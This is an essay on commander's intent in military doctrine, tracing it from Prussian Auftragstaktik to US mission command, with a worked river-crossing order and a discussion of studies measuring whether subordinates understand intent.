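# Commander's intent as a standard for judging independent action, from Auftragstaktik to autonomous military units

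## What commander's intent is and where it came from

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the result the commander wants, meant to guide subordinates when the plan fails. Many armies teach it as part of mission command, the doctrine in which subordinates decide and act within that intent. Mission command descends from Auftragstaktik, the Prussian and German practice of giving a subordinate a task and its purpose but letting him choose the method.

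Suppose a brigade has to cross a river and block a road on the far side before an enemy column escapes along it. The leading battalion orders one of its companies to seize a bridge by dawn. The captain finds the bridge destroyed, and his radio is dead. If he was told only to seize the bridge, he has to wait or guess what to do. If he was also told that the brigade must cross that morning, he can work out that he should look for a ford, secure it and send a runner back.

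A stated purpose also helps whoever later reviews the captain's conduct. His action was a departure, meaning one that differs from the order received and that he defends by appeal to the order's purpose. With no purpose on record, a reviewer can ask only whether he obeyed, which he did not, or whether things turned out well, which may have been luck. A stated purpose and stated limits give the reviewer a baseline for judging the departure. Sonnenberger (2015), then a lieutenant colonel in the German Army, wrote in *Initiative Within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik* that historical cases suggest a deviation can be assessed only afterwards, by its tactical success or failure. He thought that an army that demands initiative has to fix the acceptable degree of it beforehand.

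### The parts of an order

Commander's intent is one part of an operation order. The situation describes the enemy, the ground and the friendly forces nearby. The mission states what the unit must do and why. The concept of operations outlines how the commander expects his units to work together, and the tasks divide that work among them. Limits are explicit restrictions that apply even when the purpose seems to require breaking them: boundaries between units, rules of engagement (which govern when soldiers may use force), and decisions the commander reserves for himself. The intent usually covers the purpose, the key tasks the force as a whole must perform, and the end state, meaning the conditions the commander wants when the operation ends.

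Mission and intent are easy to confuse because a mission has its own purpose. The captain's mission is to seize the bridge so that the brigade can cross. If he can't use the bridge, knowing that purpose is enough for him to look for a ford. If he then learns that the enemy column slipped away during the night, he would still keep working on the ford if he considered only his mission's purpose. But if he knows that the brigade commander's intent is to stop the column escaping, he can see that the crossing may no longer matter and that the news is the most useful thing he can send back.

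Armies want a subordinate to know more than his immediate superior's wishes, so each commander writes his intent to serve the intents of the two levels above, a practice called nesting. For a captain commanding a company, those levels are battalion and brigade. A mission order states the result and leaves the method to the subordinate. With it comes a duty the U.S. Army calls disciplined initiative. The subordinate must act on his own judgment, within the intent, when he has no orders, when his orders no longer fit, or when an unforeseen threat or opportunity appears. Countries differ in how much room their orders leave for this judgment. By Sonnenberger's account, German orders tend to give each unit a single purpose and as few tasks as possible, while American orders attach detailed directives to each task.

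### Prussian beginnings

Gerhard von Scharnhorst's reforms after Napoleon defeated Prussia at Jena in 1806 gave later officers a starting point for Auftragstaktik, but the practice itself took shape only in the second half of the century. This is the conclusion of the German scholar Stephan Leistenschneider, whose study of the origins has never appeared in English but is summarised by the historian David Stahel in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*. The drill regulations support it. The 1812 regulations told skirmishers to rely on their own judgment, but the 1847 regulations, nearly twice as long, went back to prescribed and mechanical forms, as Sonnenberger shows. The usual account draws a more direct line from Jena. The U.S. Army's manual *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019), for example, describes Auftragstaktik as a result of the reforms that followed the battle, which it misdates to 1809.

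Prussia took a clearer step on 16 December 1858, when Prince William, its new regent, issued a Cabinet Order that admirers later called the "Magna Charta of Independence". The order criticized superiors who interfere too early. According to the order, they kill their subordinates' pleasure in the service, deny them practice in independence, and never outgrow the posts they themselves held before. The regent made it his generals' duty to oppose this habit. One of them, Prince Friedrich Karl, took up the idea in his own corps and later recorded a story about a staff officer who had calmly carried out an order. A general told the officer that the king had made him a staff officer so that he would know when to disobey.

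Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the General Staff, gave the reasoning in his *Instructions for Large Unit Commanders* of 1869. He argued that situations in war change fast, so a commander should order no more than he must and should not plan beyond what he can foresee. "The higher the authority, the shorter and more general will the orders be", and each level below adds the precision it needs. Moltke also both allowed and limited independent action. He thought it would be absurd for an officer without orders to wait for them, but that as a rule the officer does the most good by carrying out his superior's will.

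In the wars of 1864, 1866 and 1870–71, junior officers often moved without waiting for orders, especially when a neighbouring unit seemed to be in trouble, and observers credited them with making up for some of their generals' mistakes. Some commanders, however, suppressed initiative. On the eve of the battle of Gravelotte in August 1870, General August von Goeben still had to tell his subordinate generals repeatedly to act independently.

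### The dispute with the "normal tacticians"

Breech-loading rifles had made it too dangerous to fight in the old dense columns. Troops had to spread out, and a general could no longer see or direct them all. The reformers concluded that soldiers had to be able to direct themselves.

A group of officers whom historians call the normal tacticians, among them Generals Wilhelm von Scherff and Albert von Boguslawski, drew the opposite lesson. They argued that an infantry attack under modern fire had become so complicated that it would break down unless every unit knew the same formations and controlled its fire in the same way. Even brilliant commanders would achieve little with troops who lacked that common drill. The army therefore had to set precise, binding procedures in peacetime and train everyone in them uniformly. Officers could use their own judgment only within those procedures. The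 normal tacticians also worried about discipline, because an officer who had learned to act on a purpose might claim more independence than the purpose justified.

Stahel treats both worries as reasonable. The second proved well founded, because by the Second World War some senior German commanders were passing off their own plans as obedience to a general order to destroy the enemy. The first also remains, because knowing the purpose of an attack does not teach a company to coordinate its fire with the company beside it. An army that wants initiative still has to drill.

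The army sided with the reformers in its drill regulations of 1888. A battalion commander was to fight by assigning missions to his companies, and to override them only when an obvious misunderstanding or mistake threatened to take the battle in a direction he did not intend. In a signed foreword, Emperor William II threatened forced retirement for officers who reduced the leeway the regulations gave. He also told superiors to punish breaches of the parade and drill rules, but to correct misunderstandings of the section on battle by teaching.

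The argument continued until German officers had studied the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War, and Auftragstaktik prevailed in the regulations of 1906. These required a subordinate to solve the tactical problem in line with his superior's intent. If events had overtaken an order, he had to change or disregard it, report what he had done and take full responsibility. Failing to act was to be judged more severely than choosing the wrong action. The regulations also warned against officers who made arbitrary decisions and let a "know-it-all" manner replace obedience, so the drafters had evidently considered the opposing side's concerns. Stahel finds the term "Auftragstaktik" in military publications of the 1890s, while Sonnenberger dates it from 1906.

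### How evenly the Germans practised it

Regulations show what an army wanted from its officers. The historian Marco Sigg, in a 2014 book that Stahel also summarises, studied what officers did between the wars of unification and 1945. He found that Auftragstaktik was scarce at the lower tactical levels, where modern admirers tend to look for it, but that commanders at the higher operational levels insisted on their freedom and regularly went well beyond their orders.

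Sigg's evidence for the lower levels is a case study of three German divisions in the Second World War. Better radios and a custom of commanding from the front let senior officers lead so closely that their subordinates had little room to act independently and often little reason to. A 1944 training document put deviation from orders at 5 per cent. Three divisions are a small sample, and these were mostly defending on the Eastern Front in 1942 and 1943, so the finding may not apply to the fast offensives of 1940. But it fits an extensive debate in German military journals between the wars, when some officers asked whether radio had already removed the problem that Auftragstaktik was meant to solve.

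Sigg concluded that the practice depended too much on circumstances for any one definition to cover all combat operations. He also found that exceeding one's remit is hard to distinguish from acting in the spirit of the superior's intention. Even historians with access to the files struggle to say which an officer did in a given case. Stahel concludes that no golden age of Auftragstaktik ever existed. An army that adopts commander's intent therefore cannot rely on the German record to justify it, because that record includes officers who waited for orders as well as officers who ignored them.

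### Adoption by the United States

American officers began studying the Prussians soon after their victories. General William T. Sherman toured Europe in 1871–72, and Emory Upton followed in 1876. Instructors at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, then rewrote German ideas with examples from the Civil War. According to *Commander's Intent*, a 1995 history by Patterson, then a U.S. Army lieutenant colonel, one of these instructors, Eben Swift, turned a German model into the five-paragraph field order that the Army still uses. The Army's first Field Service Regulations, of 1905, drew heavily on Swift and titled the order's second paragraph "Intentions of the Commanding Officer". Under the regulations, an order "should not trespass on the province of the subordinate". If conditions might change before an order arrived, it was to stress the object and leave the means open.

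In 1906 Swift wrote that no subordinate outside the staff needed to know the commander's future intentions. Senior commanders explained their purposes in a freer document, the letter of instruction, and during the First World War the field orders of lower units carried no statement of intentions. After the war, Herbert Brees argued in his textbook *Combat Orders* that every subordinate should understand the whole plan in general terms and his own part in it. The Army's 1941 operations manual, FM 100-5, included a warning that ignorance of intentions often leads to inactivity, but it still let commanders decide who needed to be told.

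After 1945 the idea faded from the manuals. In Vietnam, helicopters let battalion and brigade commanders circle above a single company and direct its captain by radio, a practice known as the "Big Squad Leader in the Sky". Patterson suggests, though he admits he has no direct evidence, that the helicopter seemed to remove Swift's original reason for stating intentions, that a commander cannot be everywhere at once. German officers had made a similar point about radio forty years earlier.

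The U.S. Army later borrowed intent from German doctrine a second time. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Generals William DePuy and Donn Starry, who led the Army's Training and Doctrine Command in the 1970s, admired how German forces had fought outnumbered on the Eastern Front. Sigg's three divisions, however, had shown little Auftragstaktik at the tactical level on that front. Lieutenant Colonel Huba Wass de Czege, who had not read Swift, drafted a definition of intent from the German doctrine of the time for the 1982 edition of FM 100-5. The published manual mentioned intent only in a passage on mission orders, but the 1986 edition carried a definition almost identical to his draft. *Emerging Disruptive Technologies And Mission Command Principles* (Berntsen, Hürlimann and Kern, 2026) reports that by 1993 the Army defined intent as a concise expression of an operation's purpose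 and desired end state, and required every soldier to know the intent of the commanders two levels up.

Patterson thought the 1993 manual had lost part of the earlier idea. Swift and his successors had treated conveying intent as a continuing process, which the commander renewed in person or through his staff as the battle changed. In the manual, intent was a paragraph in a written order, with no apparent provision for updating it.

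The term "mission command" entered Army doctrine in 2003 and became central to it with the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2012). General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, published a white paper on it that year. The 2012 doctrine used the term for a philosophy of command, a function of the Army, and the system of people and equipment that supports it, and leaders had differing expectations of what it required. An article in War Room, the Army War College's online journal, lists overly bureaucratic garrison processes among the things that held mission command back. In the 2019 edition, the Army restored "command and control" as the name for exercising authority over forces and kept "mission command" for its approach to doing so. Commander's intent is one of the seven principles of that approach, along with mission orders, disciplined initiative, competence, willingness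 to accept risk, mutual trust and shared understanding.

The 2019 edition appears to be still in force in December 2026, though the evidence is indirect. Berntsen and his co-authors, writing in October 2026, treat it as the text that codifies the Army's leadership philosophy, and no successor has been found. On 30 June 2026 the Army inactivated the Mission Command Center of Excellence, which had prepared the edition, and moved its staff and responsibilities to the Combined Arms Command (Stenson, 2026, *Combined Arms Command inactivates Mission Command Center of Excellence*). At the ceremony, the command's head, Lieutenant General Jim Isenhower, said that the doctrine the center had taught would persist.

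## Writing the statement and setting its limits

The U.S. Army's 2019 manual lets each commander choose the format of the intent statement. The statement may include a purpose, key tasks and an end state, and it must briefly describe what would count as success. A statement longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long, according to the manual. Each element helps subordinates decide what to do, and each later helps a reviewer answer a different question about what they did.

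### The elements of the statement

The purpose gives the wider reason for the operation, and the Army tells commanders not to repeat the reason already in the mission statement. If a subordinate left his assigned task, a reviewer can use the purpose to decide whether he was pursuing something his superiors wanted and whether the task was still worth doing when he left it.

Some soldiers doubt that stating the wider purpose helps. One reader of Leakey's *Disciplined Initiative and The Commander's Intent* (2015) commented that the wider purpose of the Normandy landings would have been to defeat the Nazi regime and restore international borders, which was true but a throwaway line. Nesting partly answers this objection, because the purpose only has to connect with the intents of the commanders one and two levels up. A reviewer could not judge a unit's actions against a purpose that would fit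 every unit in the theatre, because it would excuse almost any departure from orders.

Key tasks apply to the whole force. No single unit receives them as orders, although a subordinate may infer tasks of his own from them. A key task might be to control certain ground or to have a certain effect on the enemy. The Army wants commanders to state a purpose for each one. If an officer abandons his assigned task to pursue an opportunity, a reviewer can use the key tasks to judge whether he put a local gain ahead of something the whole force needed.

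The end state describes where the commander's own force should stand in relation to the enemy, the ground and the civilian population. Subordinates use it to judge when to stop. A reviewer can compare it with what happened and ask whether an officer kept going after reaching it.

Commanders are supposed to write the statement of intent themselves. Field Marshal William Slim, who commanded the British Fourteenth Army in Burma during the Second World War, recalled that dozens of operation orders went out in his name and that the only part he drafted was the intention. In *Commander's Intent: Easy to understand, tough to articulate* (2001), the Marine Corps's staff training program reported that many commanders left the job to their staffs. The program accepted a staff draft as long as the final version reflected the commander's own view. A commander who has put his own purpose in writing before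 the battle also can't easily substitute a more convenient one when he judges a subordinate afterwards.

The trainers had also seen intents that ran to several pages. The Army's standard is that soldiers two levels down should remember and understand the statement without the order in front of them. A statement several pages long is hard to remember, so a reviewer could hardly blame a lieutenant for forgetting one of its conditions.

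### How doctrines differ

The U.S. Marine Corps has changed its view of which element is essential. In the 1990s, the president of the Marine Corps University approved a definition that made the end state compulsory and the purpose optional. In *Commander's Intent Defined*, Ettore suggested that officers short of time begin with the words "Final result desired is". His examples still included a reason, such as destroying a radar so that the enemy would have no early warning of later air attacks. By 2001, the staff training program recommended stating the purpose, method and end state. *Marine Corps Planning Process* (2010) then reduced the intent to the purpose and an idea of the end state, and classed method as guidance that "may be transitory".

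Under that 2010 edition, a Marine commander restates the mission statement's purpose in his intent and may amplify it. An Army commander is supposed to give a wider reason than the one in the mission. A Marine subordinate may therefore read the same reason twice, which makes it hard to miss. An Army subordinate has to work out how two reasons connect, but he still has the wider one to guide him if events make the narrower one obsolete.

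The German army gives more of the work to the officer who receives the order. Plischke (2016), a German infantry officer who trained with the Norwegian general staff, describes the steps in *Are OBL and Mission Command the same thing?* ("OBL" is the Norwegian abbreviation for mission command). The subordinate starts by identifying his superior's intent. He then picks the task in his order that matters most to that intent, his "essential contribution", and concentrates his free resources on it. He lists the constraints on his action. He also has to keep asking whether the situation has changed so much that his superior would not have given the order had he known about the change.

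The battalion commander makes these choices without consulting his superior. When a battalion submits its plan, the brigade checks whether the plan endangers the wider operation, but not whether the battalion analysed the order correctly. German officers can work this way partly because they all learn to command a battalion before they become second lieutenants, so a junior officer has some idea of how his superiors think. The risk is that a battalion can pick the wrong essential contribution without anyone noticing before the fighting starts.

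Norway's joint doctrine has the same principle and ranks information about what to do and why well above information about how to do it. But Norwegian staffs follow a planning procedure modelled on American and NATO practice. Plischke counted 13 points at which the brigade, the battalion commander or the companies contribute to a Norwegian battalion staff's planning. For a German staff, he counted two standard points and two that may occur. At some of the Norwegian points, the battalion has to confirm that it has understood the brigade commander's intent. Until 2015, the German army's manual described the NATO procedure as incompatible with mission-type tactics.

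Plischke worked from the two armies' manuals and his own experience, so his count describes how the procedures should run and may not match a typical exercise. He concludes that mission command has practical consequences in Germany but remains a general philosophy in Norway. That seems too harsh on the Norwegians, whose extra contacts give a brigade the chance to catch a misreading in time to correct it.

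### Key tasks and method

The U.S. Army dropped key tasks from the statement in March 2010 and restored them in May 2012. Leakey, who taught tactics at the Army's staff college, explains that commanders had turned the key tasks into a "laundry list" of everything they thought necessary. Staffs could not tell which tasks were key, and many took a long list as an instruction to adopt a particular plan.

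Leakey nevertheless thought removing the key tasks was hasty. A division's staff hears its commander's planning guidance directly, but the brigade commanders below start planning from a warning order, a short notice sent ahead of the full order. Without key tasks, the warning order gave them an optional purpose and a formulaic end state. Leakey wanted a short list in which each item states its reason. He accepted, for example, "Control border to dissuade ENY intervention" ("ENY" means enemy). He rejected "Aggressively mass effects" on an objective because any unit would do that aggressively anyway, and "Conduct river crossing" because it belongs in the concept of operations.

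Marines had a similar argument about method. Downes (1993), in *The Decline of the Mission/The Rise of Intent*, wanted the statement to leave out how to accomplish the mission and how intensely to act. In his example, a commander sees that he can gain a decisive advantage by driving the enemy in a certain direction, and he chooses one of several ways to do it. If that way fails, subordinates who know only the chosen method won't know what to do, but those who also know how he wants the enemy to move can find another way.

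Downes also argued that the statement should be about the enemy, not friendly action. That is harder to accept as a general rule, because sometimes a commander mainly wants to get his own troops somewhere or keep a town supplied, and the enemy matters only as an obstacle.

The Marine Corps trainers defended including method, arguing that subordinates understand the three-part format more easily and that it helps planners. In their own example, the purpose is to restore the border of a fictional country, and the method is to move through gaps and attack two named armoured brigades and two named artillery regiments. But if those units withdraw overnight, the method is out of date even though the border may still need restoring. An officer who then ignored the method would depart from one part of the intent to serve another, and a reviewer would have to decide which part counted.

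In the 1997 monograph *Initiative and Intent*, Ryan approached the dispute by asking what a subordinate needs to know when a plan fails. If only part of the plan fails, the subordinate needs to know the other units' roles in order to take one over. For example, if the unit assigned to breach an obstacle is late, the unit assigned to provide supporting fire can begin the breach itself, because the mission and concept of operations give it enough information. If the whole plan collapses or an unexpected opportunity appears, those parts of the order may no longer help. The subordinate then needs to know the overall purpose and the few results essential to achieving it.

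Ryan illustrated this with a team that reaches an obstacle and finds it can go around the enemy's defences to a bridge a few kilometres away. Its commander may not try unless he knows that the brigade needs troops across the river. Ryan therefore wanted orders to state the result, getting across, and not only the physical object, such as a bridge. By his account, American leaders at Remagen in 1945 were so focused on the defended bridge named in their orders that they almost ignored a second one they could easily take.

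A workable rule, drawn from Ryan's question, is that a key task belongs in the intent if it names a result that would still matter if the plan failed. Methods belong in the concept of operations, where a subordinate can abandon them without departing from the intent.

### What has to stand beside the purpose

An order has to state its limits separately from the intent. The U.S. Army describes the intent as setting the limits within which subordinates may use their initiative, but the intent rules out only actions that don't serve it. An action can serve the intent and still be one the commander would never allow, such as flattening a town to get tanks through it quickly. A purpose can also draw a subordinate away from something else he was supposed to protect, as critics say happened when Admiral Nimitz made destroying the Japanese fleet Admiral Halsey's primary task if the chance arose.

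Some limits come from law and bind the commander as well, however urgent the purpose in the statement. Wolf Graf von Baudissin, one of the founders of West Germany's armed forces, pointed out that the 1906 regulations could bring tactical advantages through planned disobedience but could not prevent war crimes. According to Plischke, Baudissin wanted soldiers to ask why their superiors wanted a result, as well as how they could contribute to it. American doctrine requires commanders to keep their soldiers within the law of war and the rules of engagement.

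The commander sets other limits himself and can lift them. He draws boundaries and phase lines, which are reference lines on the map that help units coordinate their movements. The Army wants him to draw only as many as coordination requires. If a plan breaks down, a unit can also use these lines to describe its new position or route, because everyone already has them.

The commander also identifies the decisions that only he may take. An officer who takes one of them has exceeded his authority even if he chooses well. The commander remains accountable for what his subordinates do with the authority he delegates. He is also supposed to give them enough information, troops, equipment and time for their tasks, so a reviewer should ask whether the subordinate had the means to stay within his orders.

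Reporting duties help a commander keep control while subordinates act on their own judgment. Ordinarily, the Army expects a subordinate to report what he intends to do and go ahead unless his commander forbids it. If his orders no longer fit and he has time, he should try to describe the new situation and recommend a course of action. If he has to act first, he reports when he can. These reports let the commander send support and adjust what other units are doing.

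An order can leave the method entirely open and still be strict about reports. On 4 April 1864, General Ulysses S. Grant wrote to General Sherman, telling him to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's war resources. Grant declined to give him a plan of campaign but told him to submit his own as early as he could.

### How much freedom to grant

The Army's general rule is to allow subordinates as much freedom as the acceptable risk permits. To apply it, commanders start with the six standard planning variables: mission, enemy, terrain and weather, available troops and support, time, and civil considerations. The 2019 manual lists ten more considerations.

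Four of these concern the operation: the enemy's disposition and capabilities, constraints from higher headquarters, the level of risk, and how closely units must synchronise their actions. Two concern conduct: the rules of engagement and the amount of legal and ethical ambiguity. The other four concern the force: its cohesion, its training, the trust between commander and subordinates, and their shared understanding of the situation.

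The considerations come with no weights or formula, and they often conflict. A commander may fully trust a well-trained battalion and still have to control it tightly because other units depend on its timing. The Army's examples of operations that may need centralised control include river crossings (which it calls "wet gap crossings"), air assaults and attacks through obstacles. A pursuit or an advance to find the enemy leaves more room for initiative.

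The commander can also vary control within one operation. In an air assault, the orders need to time the flight and landing precisely, but they need less detail about the ground fighting that follows. Even under tight control, subordinates have to deal with problems the commander did not foresee. A reviewer therefore has to know how much freedom the officer had at that point in the operation. Changing route without permission might be sensible in a pursuit, for example, but could cause a collision at a crossing.

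### The bridge order

Suppose a brigade must get its armour over a river before an enemy reserve arrives at 0900. One battalion is to take a bridge by 0400. It may not pass a ridge 3 km beyond the bridge, and it may not shell the town nearby. The brigade commander could write this:

> We will aggressively seize the bridge and dominate the far bank in order to set conditions for future operations. Speed is vital. Exploit every opportunity and avoid unnecessary damage to the town.

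A usable statement would look more like this:

> The brigade must get its armour across the river before the enemy reserve arrives, which we expect at 0900, so that the division does not have to fight for a crossing. We must open a crossing that can carry tanks, because the armour needs three hours to get over. We must also hold the ground overlooking the crossing so that the enemy cannot stop the column. At the end, all our armour is on the far bank facing the ridge, the enemy reserve is still beyond the ridge, and people can still live in the town.

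The battalion's task and limits follow elsewhere in the order:

> Seize the bridge by 0400 so that the armour can cross. Do not pass the ridge 3 km beyond the bridge without my permission, because our artillery will be firing on the far side. Do not fire artillery or mortars into the town. Report at once if you cannot take the bridge by 0400, if it will not carry tanks, if you open another crossing, or if you see the enemy reserve. If you cannot reach me, act within these limits and report when you can.

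The usable statement puts the bridge in the task instead of the intent. If the enemy blows up the bridge, the vague statement gives the battalion commander little to aim for. With the usable one, he knows that another bridge or a ford would do if tanks can cross it, but a footbridge would not.

The revised statement replaces "future operations" with a reason and a time. Because the armour needs three hours to cross, a crossing that opens at 0500 is late but still gives the brigade what it needs. One that opens at 0700 will get only part of the armour over by 0900, and the brigade commander may prefer to change the plan. The battalion commander can work this out for himself, and a reviewer can tell a harmless delay from a serious one. The statement also gives 0900 as an estimate, so if scouts see the reserve approaching at 0600, the battalion commander knows he has less time even though nobody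 has changed his order.

The new order omits "aggressively" and "speed is vital". Ettore gave "we will attack vigorously" as an example of a useless statement, and a reviewer could not measure vigour. "Exploit every opportunity" was harmful because, if the enemy fled over the ridge, a battalion commander could cite it to justify chasing them into his own side's artillery fire. The new order forbids that pursuit and specifies who can lift the restriction.

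"Avoid unnecessary damage" would have let an officer shell the town and argue afterwards that the damage was necessary. The new limit has no such exception and, unlike the one on the ridge, does not provide for permission to break it. The end state also mentions the town, which guides the battalion in cases the ban does not cover, such as whether to burn buildings for a smokescreen. A human officer can usually tell where a town ends, but an autonomous unit would need its edge marked on a map.

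The reporting instructions protect the rest of the brigade. If the battalion opened a ford upstream and told nobody, the tanks would still drive to the broken bridge. Because this is a river crossing, the commander keeps firm control of the timing, the ridge and the reports. He lets the battalion decide how to take the bridge, including whether to attack from one bank or send boats across to attack from both.

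## Checking that subordinates have understood

A battalion commander may remember every word of the bridge order and still not know what his superior would want if the bridge were gone. Armies usually check his understanding in four ways: his superior delivers the order in person, he repeats it back, he later explains his own plan, and finally the units rehearse together. These checks mostly show whether he knows the plan, and show less about what he would do if it failed, which is when he would need the intent.

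### Delivery, briefs and rehearsals

The U.S. Army wants commanders to deliver their intent face to face when they can, so that subordinates can ask about anything unclear. The commander can also see who looks puzzled. *Measuring Common Intent during Effects Based Planning* (Farrell, 2004) described a planning experiment in which a commander briefed staff in several countries over a computer network, for about half an hour at a time. Observers had forms for noting questions and body language, but they could not tell who had understood, because the briefings ran one way and the staff just looked at their screens.

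Even in the same room, an officer who has misunderstood may ask nothing because he thinks he has understood. The confirmation brief is meant to catch this. Immediately after receiving the order, the subordinate tells the commander how he understands the intent, what his own task and purpose are, and how his unit's mission relates to those of other units. This description comes from the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Rehearsal Types, Techniques, and Considerations*, a newsletter that follows the Army's 1997 staff manual. If the battalion commander at the river said his purpose was to deny the enemy the bridge, his superior would know at once that he had misunderstood, since someone who believed that might blow it up.

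The brief can also expose faults in the order. In Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose*, a training page, a commander says that confirmation briefs help him and his staff find gaps in the plan and discrepancies between it and his subordinates' plans. But a subordinate can repeat the intent accurately without having thought about what it requires, and at this stage he has had little time to think.

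The backbrief comes later, while the subordinate is planning, when he explains how he means to carry out the mission. His plan may reveal a misunderstanding that did not show when he repeated the order. For example, he might correctly say that the brigade needs a crossing for tanks, but leave behind the engineers who could tell him whether the bridge will hold a tank. If the commander hears this early enough, he can clarify his intent before the subordinate has built a whole plan on the mistake. The names of these checks have changed over time. An older newsletter from the Center for Army Lessons Learned also used "backbrief" for the repetition, and told subordinates to do it before leaving the orders briefing.

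After the subordinate units have issued their own orders, their commanders meet for a combined arms rehearsal. There they can check whether plans that make sense separately also work together, such as whether two battalions expect to use the same road at the same hour. In an example from the U.S. Army's *Synchronizing Operations in Time, Space, Purpose*, a commander opens by comparing his defensive positions to an American football line protecting its quarterback as he prepares to throw. The participants then fight out the plan in real time and generally skip what the earlier briefs covered.

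The most thorough rehearsal puts every soldier and vehicle on similar ground, if possible in the same weather and at the same time of day. It also takes the most time, and the enemy may see it. A commander can instead rehearse with only the leaders, on a terrain model, sketch or map, or over the radio. The terrain model is the most popular method, according to the Center for Army Lessons Learned. Small units can rehearse before the larger ones, so that each leader has tried his plan before he presents it to his superior. Since the commander often can't attend every rehearsal, he may go to the one for his main effort and send his operations officer and senior sergeant to the others.

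The Center for Army Lessons Learned recorded that, around the start of 1999, Army trainers reported that many brigade rehearsals for artillery and other fire support were "nothing more than a backbrief" or a continuation of the planning. A brigade that stops at a backbrief knows what each officer intends but hasn't tested whether their plans work together.

The U.S. Army calls understanding perishable and tells commanders to keep communicating to maintain it. This resembles the continuing process that Patterson thought the 1993 manual had lost.

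### Shattuck's study

Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Shattuck, in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* (2000), reported a study of what subordinates would do when events no longer matched the plan. Four active-duty U.S. Army battalions took part: two armour, one mechanised infantry and one cavalry squadron. Each battalion provided its commander and four company commanders. The battalion commanders and their operations officers knew the study was about intent, but the company commanders were told only that they were practising writing orders.

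Each battalion commander received a brigade order, based on a real scenario from the Army's National Training Center, to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. He and his staff had a week to write a battalion order, including a statement of intent. The company commanders then had a week to write their own orders. Before the test began, they briefed these back to him, which is one of the Army's standard checks that subordinates have understood.

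An investigator read all the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In the first, the companies could not complete their assigned missions but could still achieve what the battalion commander ultimately wanted. In the second, they had completed their missions easily and had to decide what to do next. In both cases, the battalion commander's intent contained enough information to guide them.

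The battalion commander first explained what he would expect each company commander to do. The company commanders then answered separately, and the battalion commander compared their answers with his. The 16 company commanders had two reports each, which made 32 episodes.

The battalion commanders judged that the response matched their intent in 17 episodes, or 53 per cent. Shattuck then looked at the reasoning behind those matches. In three, the company commander had misread the information and reached the expected answer by coincidence. In three others, the company commander's decision differed substantially from the battalion commander's, but the battalion commander had accepted it because the officer was "thinking along the right lines". Without these six, 11 matches remain, or 34 per cent of episodes.

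The first three clearly should not count as matches, because an officer who gets the right answer by misreading the situation will probably get the next one wrong. The case for excluding the other three is weaker. The U.S. Army holds that a shared view of a problem does not require identical solutions, and that agreeing on the outcome matters more than agreeing on the method. If those three officers were pursuing the right outcome by another route, mission command worked as intended. Counting them as matches gives 14 of 32, or 44 per cent. Shattuck reports no similar check of the 15 mismatches, some of which may also have served the commander's purpose in a way he had not thought of.

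The officers who matched their commander's intent first worked out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred specifically to the procedures and intent statement in the battalion order, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring companies before acting.

Those who failed to match it generally did not refer to the intent statement at all. They also made other mistakes. One decided to move his company with too little time, so the enemy would have struck its flank on the way. A few would not act until they had more information. Some failed to take reports of enemy units into account. Others stuck to their assigned mission even when a major event nearby put the battalion's larger aim at risk. Sometimes the two commanders meant different things by the same doctrinal term, such as "delay".

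Only some of these failures come from misunderstanding the intent. An officer who misjudges how long a move will take can choose badly even if he knows exactly what his commander wants, and a better intent statement wouldn't help him. A disagreement over "delay" is easier to fix, since the commander can ask each subordinate what he takes the word to mean.

The company commanders had worked for their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months. Those who had served longer did not appear to do better. This is surprising because armies often expect officers who know each other well to need fewer words. But sixteen officers are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from long service, and time spent under the same commander does not measure how often the two discussed tactics.

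### How much weight the figures can bear

Shattuck's percentages have a wide margin of error. If the 32 episodes were independent, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 36 to 69 per cent for the battalion commanders' own count and from about 20 to 52 per cent for the stricter count.

However, the eight episodes in each battalion were not independent, because they shared one intent statement, one pair of situation reports and one judge. A battalion commander who wrote badly or marked harshly would have lowered all eight results. If results within a battalion had a correlation of only 0.1, and it could be higher, the 32 episodes would carry about as much information as 19 independent ones, and the interval around the stricter figure would widen to roughly 17 to 57 per cent.

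The study also had no comparison group of officers who received the same order without the intent statement, so there is no way to tell how much the statement helped. Four battalions cannot represent the whole Army of the 1990s, let alone other armies or the Army of 2026. Even so, the study gives commanders good reason not to treat a successful backbrief as proof of understanding. The company commanders had spent a week writing their own orders and had briefed them back, yet they still often chose something their superior did not expect.

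### Ranking courses of action

Shattuck's method depended on someone deciding whether two answers were the same. *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent* (Winner, Freeman and colleagues, 2007) used a measure that needs less judgment. In a simulated law enforcement task, people ranked possible courses of action, and the researchers calculated how closely the subordinates' rankings agreed with the commander's.

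The usual formula for this is Spearman's rank correlation. When nobody ties two options, it is:

r = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of options, d is the difference between the two ranks an option receives, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. A result of 1 means identical rankings, and −1 means that one ranking is the reverse of the other. Suppose a commander and a subordinate each rank five options:

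| Option | Commander's rank | Subordinate's rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so the result is 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

Winner and colleagues used the measure to compare different ways of writing an intent. Some statements listed the specific actions the commander preferred, while others gave the values subordinates should use to prioritise actions. When the mission changed unexpectedly, subordinates and their commander agreed more if the statement had given values.

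The bridge order suggests why. A commander might write that if the enemy destroys the bridge, he prefers the ford to the north. That preference is useless if the ford has flooded. If he writes instead that getting tanks across on time matters more than keeping the battalion together, his subordinate can compare options the commander never considered. The finding also fits the rule that an intent should contain results that would still matter if the plan failed. But the finding comes from a single simulated task outside the military, and soldiers under fire may not weigh values as carefully.

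A subordinate's ranking can correlate highly with his commander's even when they disagree about the best option. In the example above, the subordinate scores 0.8 but would choose option B, which might mean shelling the town, while his commander wants A. Another subordinate might rank the five options 1, 2, 5, 4, 3. He scores only 0.6 but would do what his commander wanted. In battle an officer carries out one option, so a commander should look at the first choice before the overall score.

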